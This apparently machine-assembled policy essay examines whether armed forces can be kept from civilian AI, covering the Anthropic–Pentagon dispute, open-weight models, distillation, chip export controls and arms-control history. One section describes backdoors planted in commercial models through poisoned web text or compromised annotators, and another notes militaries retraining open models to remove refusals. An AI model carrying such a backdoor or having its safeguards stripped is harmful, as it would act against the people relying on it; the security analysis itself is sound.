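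The evidence that Claude would fail soldiers was fairly thin. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on two pieces of evidence, Claude's refusals to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's assertion that a potential military operation would break its terms. The refusals appear to be the ones Lin examined at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. But the majority asked only whether the Pentagon's fear was reasonable, and resolved doubts in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

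The difference in wording explains why the courts could disagree about what counts as a supply chain risk, but not why they disagreed about free speech. On that question, they drew opposite conclusions from much the same history. The D.C. Circuit reasoned that the refused contract term must have caused the break because the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years, while Lin reasoned that the public criticism must have caused it because the Pentagon had tolerated the restrictions for two years. Lin had the stronger direct evidence, since Michael's memo mentions the press. But the memo also mentions the terms of service, and the administration's deadline was for accepting the Pentagon's terms, not for ending the criticism.

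### Where the case stands

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. On November 18, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the request still appeared to be pending in early December. Such requests usually fail, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) gives this one a better chance than most because of the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely. The D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

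For now, both rulings stand. Lin's injunction blocks the wider ban, so other federal agencies may use Claude, and contractors may use it in business unrelated to the Pentagon. The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its own systems and forbid contractors to use it in work for the department. Steptoe noted that by mid-October the Pentagon had still not posted the formal exclusion order it needs to apply the ban broadly. On November 20, when asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, Michael said it was not using it for "war activities" or supply chain activities, which leaves open whether it was using Claude for other work.

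### What the rivals accepted

OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, according to Huamani (2026), in *Judge*. OpenAI has said it secured assurances similar to those Anthropic wanted. Amodei did not believe this, and in a leaked memo to staff he dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater".

AP reported in May that one company's agreement with the Pentagon includes language on human oversight of any mission in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously. The agreement also requires uses to be consistent with constitutional rights and civil liberties. This is modest evidence, because AP's source was anonymous and AP did not name the company, but it suggests the Pentagon will sign a contract that addresses both of Anthropic's concerns. Together with Michael's "very close" email, it also suggests the remaining disagreement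 was mainly about who would have the final say.

Similar wording can still permit very different things. A rule requiring human oversight would arguably allow fifty drones to pick their own targets while a soldier watches and can call them back, but a ban on lethal autonomous warfare probably would not. A promise to respect constitutional rights adds little to a clause that already requires lawful use, so it does little to address Anthropic's complaint that the law permits too much.

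Two of the new suppliers, Nvidia and Reflection, make open models, which Michael has called a priority as an "American alternative" to Chinese ones. Open models also suit the Pentagon after its recent dispute with a supplier. If it holds its own copy of a model and can retrain it, the developer has much less to withhold, and the Pentagon may be able to train away refusals it dislikes.

### The price of switching

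The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, and it was still using Anthropic's models to support operations in the war with Iran after the talks had collapsed, Freedom Bunker reports, citing CNBC. Officials elsewhere in the government wanted more from Anthropic. In April, news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun deploying Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. Michael described Mythos as a separate national security matter.

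Contractors were harmed too. Trade associations told the California court of "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray", and said their members had to re-engineer products that contained Claude. One Anthropic partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to weapons.

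Anthropic feared that the full set of government measures would cost it at least half of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and billions of dollars in 2026. Instead, it prospered and went public in November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. A company that sells mainly to civilians can evidently afford to lose some military business. But Lin attributed Anthropic's success partly to the injunction she had issued in March, which stopped the measures from taking full effect. A smaller company without that protection might have done much worse.

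The Pentagon could replace Claude because other companies made comparable models and wanted the work. Hegseth told Amodei in February that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Michael later said that relying on one company would have been irresponsible, and on May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven other companies for its classified networks. As with Maven, the refusal changed who supplied the military more than what the military could do, because Anthropic's exceptions applied only to its own model and the Pentagon remains free to seek the same uses from other companies.

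The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is good evidence that one company cannot impose a use restriction on a customer with alternatives. It is much weaker evidence on whether armed forces could manage without commercial AI, because the Pentagon never had to try. Anthropic wanted to keep selling Claude for nearly all uses, and the Pentagon ended the arrangement.

No one has tested what would happen if all the leading companies jointly refused the same uses. Some of their staff might support it. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief on Anthropic's side, in their personal capacities, while their employers were supplying the Pentagon. But a joint refusal would leave the Pentagon with fewer alternatives and more reason to compel the companies. Hegseth had already raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act against a single company when he could still turn to others.

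## Could armed forces be kept away from AI that civilians can use?

If every leading American and Chinese AI company stopped supplying armed forces but kept selling to everyone else, those forces could still download models, hire contractors to adapt them, copy the abilities of commercial models, train their own, steal companies' models, or force companies to supply them.

### Models anyone can download

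Anyone can download an open-weight model for almost nothing, and once its weights are public, it is too late to refuse armed forces access. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* points out that no company can enforce its limits after the download. Some models also have few limits to begin with. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks that SaferAI, a safety non-profit, gave it.

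By late 2026 the best open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measPhotures the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score. On December 3 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the lag has averaged four months since January, and compares the gap in ability to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

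The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lag by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests whose data is private. On hacking, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as the United States makes it harder to rent advanced chips abroad and American companies guard against copying. Companies may also have stronger models that they have not released.

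A six-month-old model can still be dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how GLM 5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update.

Running a large model costs more than downloading it. Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, takes up about 1.56 terabytes and needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware). A defence ministry can afford to run it in a data centre, but a ship or a field headquarters may have room for only one server. On an index where the top score was about 63, the best open model that fits on one server scored about 53, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 40.

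The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss, so the Pentagon would probably avoid Chinese open models even when they are the best available. If only American companies refused to supply armed forces, the Pentagon might have to rely on a model like Ergo, while China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) could use the Chinese model Kimi. By Raschka's measure, that would put the Pentagon about three months behind the PLA.

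An army short of engineers can pay a contractor to fine-tune a downloaded model on military data. Fine-tuning is cheap, but it mostly adds specialist skill, so the original model limits what the adapted one can do. Scale AI, an American data company, adapted Meta's open-weight Llama into Defense Llama, which helps with command, targeting and writing reports. Chinese military researchers also used Llama to build a tool called ChatBIT, although Meta's terms forbade military use. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* lists both as demonstrations, based on public information up to 2024. They show that contractors and military researchers can adapt open models, but not that armies rely on the results.

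### Copying a closed model's abilities

Armies can also use models they cannot download to train their own. In this process, called distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers to many questions and trains a smaller model on them. The developer pays for the queries and a modest amount of training, and can run the resulting model on its own machines.

Reuters examined more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that researchers linked to the PLA use distillation widely, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). PLA Unit 96941, which works on intelligence and cyber warfare, judged outside models unsuitable for classified information, so it had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code and used the summaries to train a Chinese model designed to run entirely inside military networks. The PLA's National University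 of Defence Technology used distillation to shrink an image-processing model so that it could help a drone navigate and pick targets without a communications link.

Most of this is research, and it is unclear how much of it soldiers use. GPT-3.5 was far behind the best models by the time the unit's paper appeared in 2025. But the papers show why it is hard to keep armies from using a model sold to civilians. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, yet researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used it to generate training data for monitoring social media. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese AI laboratories had sent Claude millions of queries through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China's Nation-State Hacking Operations*. To stop this completely, a company would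 have to check who all its civilian customers were and what they did with the answers.

### State laboratories, theft and compulsion

Training a frontier model in a state laboratory is the most expensive option. Writing from Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) argue in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that the national laboratories and the rest of the defence establishment work on AI at too small a scale to avoid being surprised by rivals. They also think national security agencies lack computing infrastructure and buy things too slowly. For comparison, they mention a $100 billion computer that Microsoft and OpenAI were discussing. Laboratory staff have an interest in saying their laboratories need more, and these three do call for a large-scale effort to explore the threats AI could create. But they also want closer partnerships with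 AI companies so that national security agencies can use frontier models. If the United States needs the companies' help despite having its nuclear weapons laboratories, most other countries would probably need it more.

A government can save money by starting from someone else's weights. Rakuten AI 3.0, which the Japanese government helped fund, was Japan's largest model when it appeared in March 2026. Its configuration files showed that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, is built on Alibaba's Qwen. Both are civilian projects, but a defence ministry could do the same and would get a model close to the open-weight frontier.

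A state that stole a closed model's weights would get frontier performance and pay only for the theft and the chips to run the model. It would get no updates, so its copy would fall behind unless the state could improve it or steal again. Chinese hackers have targeted proprietary AI research and models, but Infosecurity Magazine reports no case in which they obtained a frontier model's weights.

A government could openly compel a company to supply its army with a frontier model. The US Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept defence contracts and fill them ahead of other orders. In 2020 the government used it to make General Motors prioritise federal orders for ventilators, which the company was already preparing to build. The government pays for what it orders, so the main drawbacks are political and legal.

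It is less clear whether the Act would let the government make a company change a model. The regulations generally allow a supplier to refuse an order for something it does not supply, and a company could argue that a version retrained to drop its refusals is a different product. Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic but chose the supply chain designation instead, so that dispute did not test this argument. Compulsion would also work better for supplying an existing model than for developing the next one, because engineers who object can resign.

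A joint refusal could therefore delay armed forces by several months and cause them expense and inconvenience, but it couldn't keep them away from capable AI. The delay would last only while governments chose not to compel the companies.

### Why states seldom hold back their own armies

A government could order its armed forces not to use AI, and then none of these routes would matter. A simple game shows why few governments want to do this alone.

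Two equal states, A and B, each decide whether their armies will use AI. A state that uses it loses 2 points a year through spending, accidents and the risk of unintended war. If only one army uses AI, its state gains 5 points from the military advantage and the other state loses 5. If both armies use it, the advantages cancel out.

| | B abstains | B uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| **A abstains** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −5, B: +3 |
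| **A uses AI** | A: +3, B: −5 | A: −2, B: −2 |

A does better by using AI whatever B does. If B abstains, A gets 3 points instead of 0, and if B uses AI, A loses 2 points instead of 5. B faces the same choice, so both states use AI and lose 2 points a year, although both would be better off if neither used it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which Dasdan sees in AI development generally. The numbers are invented, but in this game the outcome depends only on whether the advantage of using AI alone (5) exceeds the loss from using it (2).

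Being able to see what the other state does can change the outcome. Suppose both states promise to abstain, and each will use AI permanently once it catches the other cheating. If A cheats and B notices after a year, A gains 3 points in the first year and loses 2 in every later year, compared with keeping its promise. By the end of the third year, A is 1 point worse off overall. If B takes five years to notice, A gains 15 points before the losses begin and is not worse off overall until the thirteenth year. If B never notices, A is always better off cheating.

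So restraint depends on how quickly states can catch cheating and how much they care about later years. B might take a long time to notice that A's targeting staff had started using a civilian model. A government that expects a war next spring won't be deterred by losses three years away. And if both armies already use AI, neither state gains by stopping first, even if everyone can see it stop.

Restraint becomes much easier if military AI works badly. Suppose the advantage of using it alone is worth only 1 point, while the downside of using it is still 2. A state that uses AI alone loses 1 point, and if its rival uses AI too, it loses 2. Each state does better by abstaining whatever the other does, so neither needs a treaty or inspectors.

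Armies have reasons to doubt AI. A model often performs much worse in conditions that differ from its training data, so one that learned to recognise vehicles in forests may misidentify them in a desert. Colville's *The Central Military Commission on AI in the Army* reports that researchers at the Chinese commission, which commands the PLA, have written of a "trust crisis" because nobody can see how AI reaches its decisions. The Ploughshares Monitor's *The dilemma of dual-use AI* (2023) predicts that operators will distrust civilian AI adapted for combat, because it was not designed for such dangerous conditions and enemies will attack its weaknesses.

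But doubting that military AI works may not be enough to stop a government from using it. Suppose a government expects an advantage of 5 points if military AI works and 1 point if it doesn't. With a 30 per cent chance that it works, the expected advantage is 2.2 points (0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 1), which still exceeds the downside of 2. The government will therefore use AI even though it thinks AI probably won't work. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* similarly warns that policymakers may overestimate AI's effect on war because they fear investing too little.

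The PLA's purchases fit this pattern. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* describes a study by three Georgetown University researchers of thousands of the PLA's procurement requests from the past three years. Many requests set short deadlines suited to quick, fairly cheap tests. The researchers concluded that China is experimenting with what is already available and expects small gains to add up. Cheap trials make sense for an army that is unsure whether AI works, and they leave it with working systems if AI does work.

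The game treats military AI as a single decision, which is a serious simplification. Payroll software gives an army little advantage, but it is cheap and poses little danger, while a weapon that attacks the wrong people can do its owner great harm. A government might well keep the software and give up the weapon.

### A separate track for military AI

*Mind the Gap* argues that armies may need to avoid commercial AI models for their own security, because an enemy has many opportunities to interfere with such a model before the army receives it. The paper is by Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, and Meredith Whittaker of the messaging service Signal.

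Developers train these models on large amounts of text from the web, so an attacker can plant harmful examples on pages that developers are likely to collect. The many people who write and score training examples could also be bribed, careless or hostile. Planted text or a compromised worker could leave a backdoor, which makes a model behave normally until it meets a particular trigger and then do something else. Running the model on a closed military network would not remove a backdoor already in its weights. Armed forces normally require traceability, a record of where every part of a system came from, and commercial models lack such a record.

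*Mind the Gap* also warns about the use of civilians' personal data. Companies collect this data to train models or sell advertising, and an army could use a model trained on it to help decide whom to watch or attack. Enemies can buy access to the same models. The paper therefore calls for developers to remove personal data from training sets, which would change civilian AI as well as military AI.

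Some officials have shared the security concern. The US Navy's chief information officer, Jane Rathbun, said commercial models had inherent vulnerabilities and were "not recommended for operational use cases". The Pentagon has since put several of these models on its classified networks. That shows the Pentagon thinks the benefits justify the risk, but the models could still have backdoors.

Building separate models would solve only part of the problem. *Mind the Gap* concedes that they would still make mistakes, and that an enemy who could observe their answers might still extract information from them. The paper's own examples support this concession. It says that Lavender and Gospel, Israeli systems that helped select targets in Gaza, contributed to many civilian deaths through error-prone predictions, although neither was a foundation model, the kind that chatbot companies build.

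The usual objection to purpose-built models is that they would be weaker or arrive too late. For general office and analytical work, the evidence mostly supports this. The official who found a private Claude subscription far more productive than government systems is one anecdote, but the national security agencies' lack of computing infrastructure also supports the objection. Generous and colleagues note that even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade. Software can be faster, but a defence ministry that took even two years to field a model would be much further behind than one that downloaded Ergo.

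The reply is weaker for narrow tasks. A drone that has to recognise a tank does not need a frontier model's other abilities, and it may not be able to carry a computer that runs one. *Mind the Gap* argues that a small model built for one military task can do that task better than a general one. An army could also record where all the data for such a model came from, which is hardly possible for a model trained on trillions of words from the web.

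Military and civilian AI may be hard to keep apart, though. Unit 96941 got a model that ran only on military networks by training it on summaries from GPT-3.5. Any errors or manipulation in those summaries could have passed into the military model. An army that wanted real traceability would have to give up the two cheapest ways to catch up, distillation and open weights.

If states kept military and civilian AI separate, they might accept inspections more readily. Inspectors could visit a military AI laboratory without seeing the models that run a country's banks and factories, which would reduce the security risk that Vaynman and Volpe describe. But inspectors would still have to check that the army was not secretly using civilian models.

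## What happened when chip export controls targeted only military users?

For years the United States tried to keep American computer chips from China's armed forces while letting ordinary Chinese companies buy them. In October 2022 it restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to all Chinese buyers, military or civilian. This is the closest there is to a real test of a military-only restriction that a government later replaced with a general one, but it is imperfect because the United States imposed both restrictions on a rival and accepted no limit on its own forces.

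### Controls on military buyers

The earlier rules were mainly end-user controls, meaning export rules that depend on who will use a product or for what purpose, so a Chinese bank could freely buy the same chips that were restricted for military users. The US Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations, and suppliers need a licence to sell them American technology. According to the department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the United States listed four Chinese organisations in 2015 over supercomputers that it believed were supporting nuclear weapons work. It added five more in 2019 over very powerful computers and military ties, and another seven in 2021 for supporting China's military. Other rules applied only if an American supplier knew that it was contributing to a prohibited project.

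A military laboratory on the list could easily get around the controls. Suppose it wants eight GPUs. A small trading company that is not on any list orders them, tells the distributor they are for an office, and resells them to the laboratory. The distributor has no reason to suspect anything, and if the US government later lists the trading company, its owner can register another one.

*Silicon Twist*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), identified 24 contracts for 97 AI chips among 66,000 purchase records that PLA units and state-owned defence companies published in 2020. American companies, mostly Nvidia, Xilinx, Intel and Microsemi, designed nearly all of the chips. The report found no public order for a high-end AI chip from a Chinese designer. The PLA bought chips through intermediaries and dummy corporations, according to Defense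 One's *US Chips Are Paving China's Path to AI Superiority* (2022).

Ninety-seven chips is a tiny number, and secret purchases would not appear in public records, so the study is much better evidence of how the PLA bought chips than of how many it had. It also found that the PLA often bought finished AI systems from universities and private companies, which had bought American chips themselves, so a crackdown on dummy companies would not close this gap. CSET concluded that end-user controls were probably insufficient and suggested controlling chips by their technical features instead. But it warned that a complete embargo on chips for China would alienate American allies and endanger the US chip industry.

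### The switch to performance and destination

The October 2022 rule adopted the idea of controlling chips by their technical features. A chip needed a licence for export to China if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The data rate matters because developers train large models on many chips that constantly share results. The processing score is the number of operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For example, a chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores 300 × 16 = 4,800. The government would normally refuse a licence, whether the buyer was military or civilian.

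The main reason was China's policy of military-civil fusion. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the policy made it harder to tell which goods were meant for military use, and so weakened controls that relied on the supplier's knowledge. A civilian buyer might be honest about its plans and still end up working for the army.

The United States also had trouble checking on buyers. American officials visit foreign customers to confirm that goods are being used as promised, but they need the host government's cooperation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) announced a penalty for obstruction. If a government held up a check for 60 days, the customer would go on an "Unverified List", and after another 60 days the customer could move to the Entity List. Vaynman and Volpe's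 theory predicts this kind of trouble, since China had little reason to let a rival inspect its technology companies.

Nvidia soon made two chips for China, the A800 and H800, whose slower connections to other chips kept them below the 600-gigabyte limit. CSET explained that in October 2023 the government dropped the connection speed test and relied mainly on a score for processing power. A data-centre chip now needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800, or if it scored at least 1,600 and had a high "performance density", which is its score relative to its area. The density test was meant to stop companies buying many small chips that together matched a restricted one, according to Export Compliance Daily. For example, three chips that score 1,600 each add up to 4,800.

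Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit under the revised limits. China imported almost $18 billion worth before the United States began requiring a licence for it in April 2025. Exporters can measure a chip's performance, unlike a buyer's intentions, but the government has to keep changing the performance threshold.

### What China can buy now

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. Officials had come to fear that a complete ban was speeding up China's development of its own chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Since January 2026 the Commerce Department has considered applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists terms including independent testing in the United States,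 screening of customers, a 25 per cent tariff, and a cap on sales to China at half the quantity sold to American customers. Buyers also may not use the chips for military purposes, according to The Independent's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight*. For these chips, the United States again relies partly on a promise about how they will be used.

The licences show how difficult that is. By May 2026 the department had approved 879,000 of the 3.4 million chips companies had asked to sell, according to figures the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November. Tencent got approval for 150,000, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, as Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* points out, and together they account for about 31 per cent of the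 approved chips. That doesn't mean the PLA would have received any, but the department had approved as civilian customers companies that the Pentagon had classed as military.

China has received far fewer chips than the United States approved. Chinese companies held back from buying after guidance from Beijing, which wants them to use domestic chips and reportedly worries about hidden vulnerabilities in chips that pass through the United States. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter to late October, then announced on November 17 that it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why. As of early December, vetted Chinese companies are still allowed to buy the H200 and H20 under licence. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remain barred, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

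Chinese companies could also use data centres in countries such as Malaysia to rent the chips they were not allowed to buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* reports that chip imports to South-East Asia rose as sales to China fell. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. The rule also requires licences for chips going to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, because of the risk of smuggling, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Except for some commercial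 recommendation systems, the computing limit depends on where the customer is based, regardless of any military ties.

### Smuggling and the PLA's shopping list

Smugglers have also evaded the general controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they had brought chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The likely range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations allege that almost 300,000 were diverted, including $2.5 billion worth of chips in servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro. Epoch AI had to guess how much smuggling went undetected. Its second estimate, based on the number of dealers in China and how much each might sell, roughly agreed with the first.

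The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, attributes 22 per cent of China's AI computing power to smuggled chips and another 24 per cent to chips rented abroad, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*. Excluding the rented computing, the smuggled share would be 29 per cent, close to Epoch AI's figure. If these estimates are right, nearly half of China's AI computing came through channels the United States had banned or has since moved to close.

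The PLA has kept asking for American chips. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick) reports hundreds of requests between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025, for example, a military laboratory requested sixteen H100s to help model how objects appear to infrared and other sensors. Another unit sought time on a supercomputer and required the supplier to have certain Nvidia chips. The PLA may also get access to chips through universities. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about six months, and that most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry.

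The number of chips the PLA received is less certain. WireScreen, a company that analyses Chinese business records, traced a network of 374 organisations involved in military purchasing and concluded that the controls had caused shortages without stopping the PLA's access. But The Wire China, reporting on WireScreen's research, notes that the records do not show whether restricted chips reached the military. The records are good evidence that the PLA wanted the chips and that many suppliers, including firms with a single employee, were willing to try to supply them.

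### Did the general controls slow Chinese AI?

The controls have made computing power scarce in China. In testimony to Congress in June 2026, Feith cited estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker, would produce only 1 to 2 per cent as much AI computing capacity as the United States that year. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's output at under 4 per cent of Nvidia's. Smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. After the November rule, Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, abandoned a $150 million deal for data-centre capacity in Indonesia, and its rival Zhipu may have to delay its next model by several months. The timing suggests that the lost computing capacity mattered, though companies miss release dates for many reasons.

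Chinese models trail their American counterparts by much less than Chinese chips do. Mahmood, in testimony to Congress, cites an estimate that the models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, and Kimi's lag is now only about three months. Smuggled chips, rented chips and the copying of American models by distillation explain some of this. Chan, also testifying to Congress, argues that limited computing power helped push Chinese companies to make their models more efficient. Nobody knows how good Chinese models would be if the companies had been able to buy all the chips they wanted. The controls have probably delayed their progress by months, and there is little sign of a delay of years.

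Critics argue that the controls will backfire by driving China to make its own chips. Huawei now spends more than $27 billion a year on research and development, and its founder has thanked Trump for the restrictions. So far the results are small, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to fall to around 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. The danger for the United States is in the longer term, and relaxing the controls may not remove it, since Beijing discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H200 chip even after Washington allowed them.

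Judgments of this record depend on what the controls were meant to achieve. Helen Toner of CSET told Wiblin, a podcast host, in September 2025 that there had been "very little agreement" on their goal. If the goal was to keep American chips out of military laboratories, the general controls have a weakness, because a laboratory that needs sixteen H100s can get them from a small smuggler. If the goal was to limit the AI available to the PLA, the controls make more sense. McFaul and Bresnick found that the PLA was seeking systems built on models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and other civilian companies, for uses that included cyberattacks and controlling groups of unmanned vehicles. Some of those companies had trained their models on American chips. A chip shortage that slows these companies also slows the PLA, and a ban on sales to military units alone would not cause such a shortage.

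### Denying a rival and agreeing on restraint

The case is strong evidence that a government will struggle to deny a widely sold technology to a rival's army while supplying the rest of the country. The army wanted the chips, its government did not want to stop it, and American officials could not track the chips after a sale. Extending the restriction to everyone removed the need to identify military buyers, but it hurt civilian companies and created a large black market.

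An agreement between the United States and China to limit their own militaries would work differently from export controls. The United States had to catch dummy companies because it had no authority over the PLA. The Chinese government, which commands the PLA, could order it not to use AI for a particular task and would not need to track chips. The PLA's evasion of American controls is therefore weak evidence of whether it would obey its own government.

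The experience with chip controls is more useful for judging whether the United States would believe a Chinese promise. Analysts have read thousands of Chinese military purchasing documents and still cannot tell how many restricted chips the Chinese military received, and models are even harder to track than chips. If American officials think that any Chinese company may be working for the army, a promise that covers only the army will not reassure them much.

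The controls also didn't test what China would accept in return for American restraint, because the United States offered none. China's commerce ministry called the November rule an abuse of export controls and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A country can object to a rival's embargo and still be willing to accept limits that bind both sides. But American diplomats have reasons to doubt that China would keep such an agreement. Toner said the consensus was that China had resumed stealing trade secrets within months of its 2015 promise to stop, and that many people now working on AI policy had previously worked on cyber policy.

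## Can particular military uses of AI be banned?

A treaty that bound both the United States and China could restrict particular uses of AI instead of chips or models. Scharre and Lamberth make the most careful case for such restrictions. They studied the history of arms control, from ancient bans on poison to modern missile treaties, to find out why some limits held and others collapsed.

### What successful bans have in common

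Governments first have to want a ban, and that depends above all on how useful the weapon is. They weigh its usefulness against how horrible it is: it may cause needless suffering, kill civilians indiscriminately or set off a war. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than poison gas, but states have kept them because nothing else is as powerful. Gas has some use, since even the threat of it makes enemy troops fight in masks that make it harder to breathe and aim. But most states have decided that this advantage isn't worth the suffering or the risk that the enemy will respond with gas.

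A ban that everyone wants can still fail. It needs a clear line that armies can keep to and rivals can check, and a ban is easier to reach when only a few countries have to agree. The rules for submarines in the First World War were clear, but navies could not keep to them. A submarine was supposed to surface, give warning and take a merchant crew aboard before sinking the ship. Germany tried this at first but did not keep it up, because a submarine on the surface was vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship.

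Accidents can also destroy a limit. Britain and Germany began the Second World War by bombing only military targets. In August 1940 German bombers strayed off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, Hitler ordered the Blitz, and the restraint ended. A rule that let autonomous weapons attack military vehicles but not civilian ones could break down in the same way. If a weapon misread an image and hit a civilian vehicle, the enemy might take it for a deliberate violation.

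Scharre and Lamberth find that banning a weapon outright usually works better than regulating when and where armies may use it. But negotiators can't ban "AI" as a whole, because there is no agreed definition of it. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, their 2023 follow-up, compares such a ban to nineteenth-century states promising "no industrialization". Those states did write rules for submarines, aircraft, poison gas and exploding bullets, without restricting engines or chemistry. Some of the rules failed, but not because the weapons were hard to define or because civilians used the same technology.

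Two of the historical examples clearly restrict only military use. Police may use tear gas on rioters, but the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids armies to use it on enemy soldiers. Police and gun owners use expanding bullets, which many armies have renounced since an 1899 declaration. Tear gas seems to contradict Dasdan's claim that nobody can restrict a technology for armies while permitting it for civilians. But armies gave up little in either case, and they do not always obey. In 2024, international inspectors found tear gas in samples from Ukrainian trenches.

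Governments have broken binding treaties and kept informal promises, so Lamberth and Scharre conclude that an agreement's legal status has little effect on whether it works, and that fear of reprisal matters more. They cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Syria's government, however, did not face that threat when it gassed people who could not respond in kind. Fear of reprisal may also fail to protect a ban on autonomous weapons, because a state with good ones may not fear a weaker enemy's poor ones.

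### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 shows how a treaty can regulate an industrial technology by its purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Phosgene, for example, killed many soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. The treaty allows a company to make thousands of tonnes of it for that use but forbids an army to put it in even one shell.

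Inspectors can't observe intentions, so the treaty also regulates things they can check. It sorts the most worrying chemicals into three lists, with the strictest limits on those that have the fewest peaceful uses. Member states declare the plants that handle more than set amounts, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit them. The inspectors can compare a plant's equipment and records with its declaration and ask about any missing chemicals.

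By July 2023, the member states of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes of chemical agents, with inspectors checking the work. Few arms control agreements have removed so much of a weapon that armies already owned. But the treaty did not stop Syria, which joined in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons.
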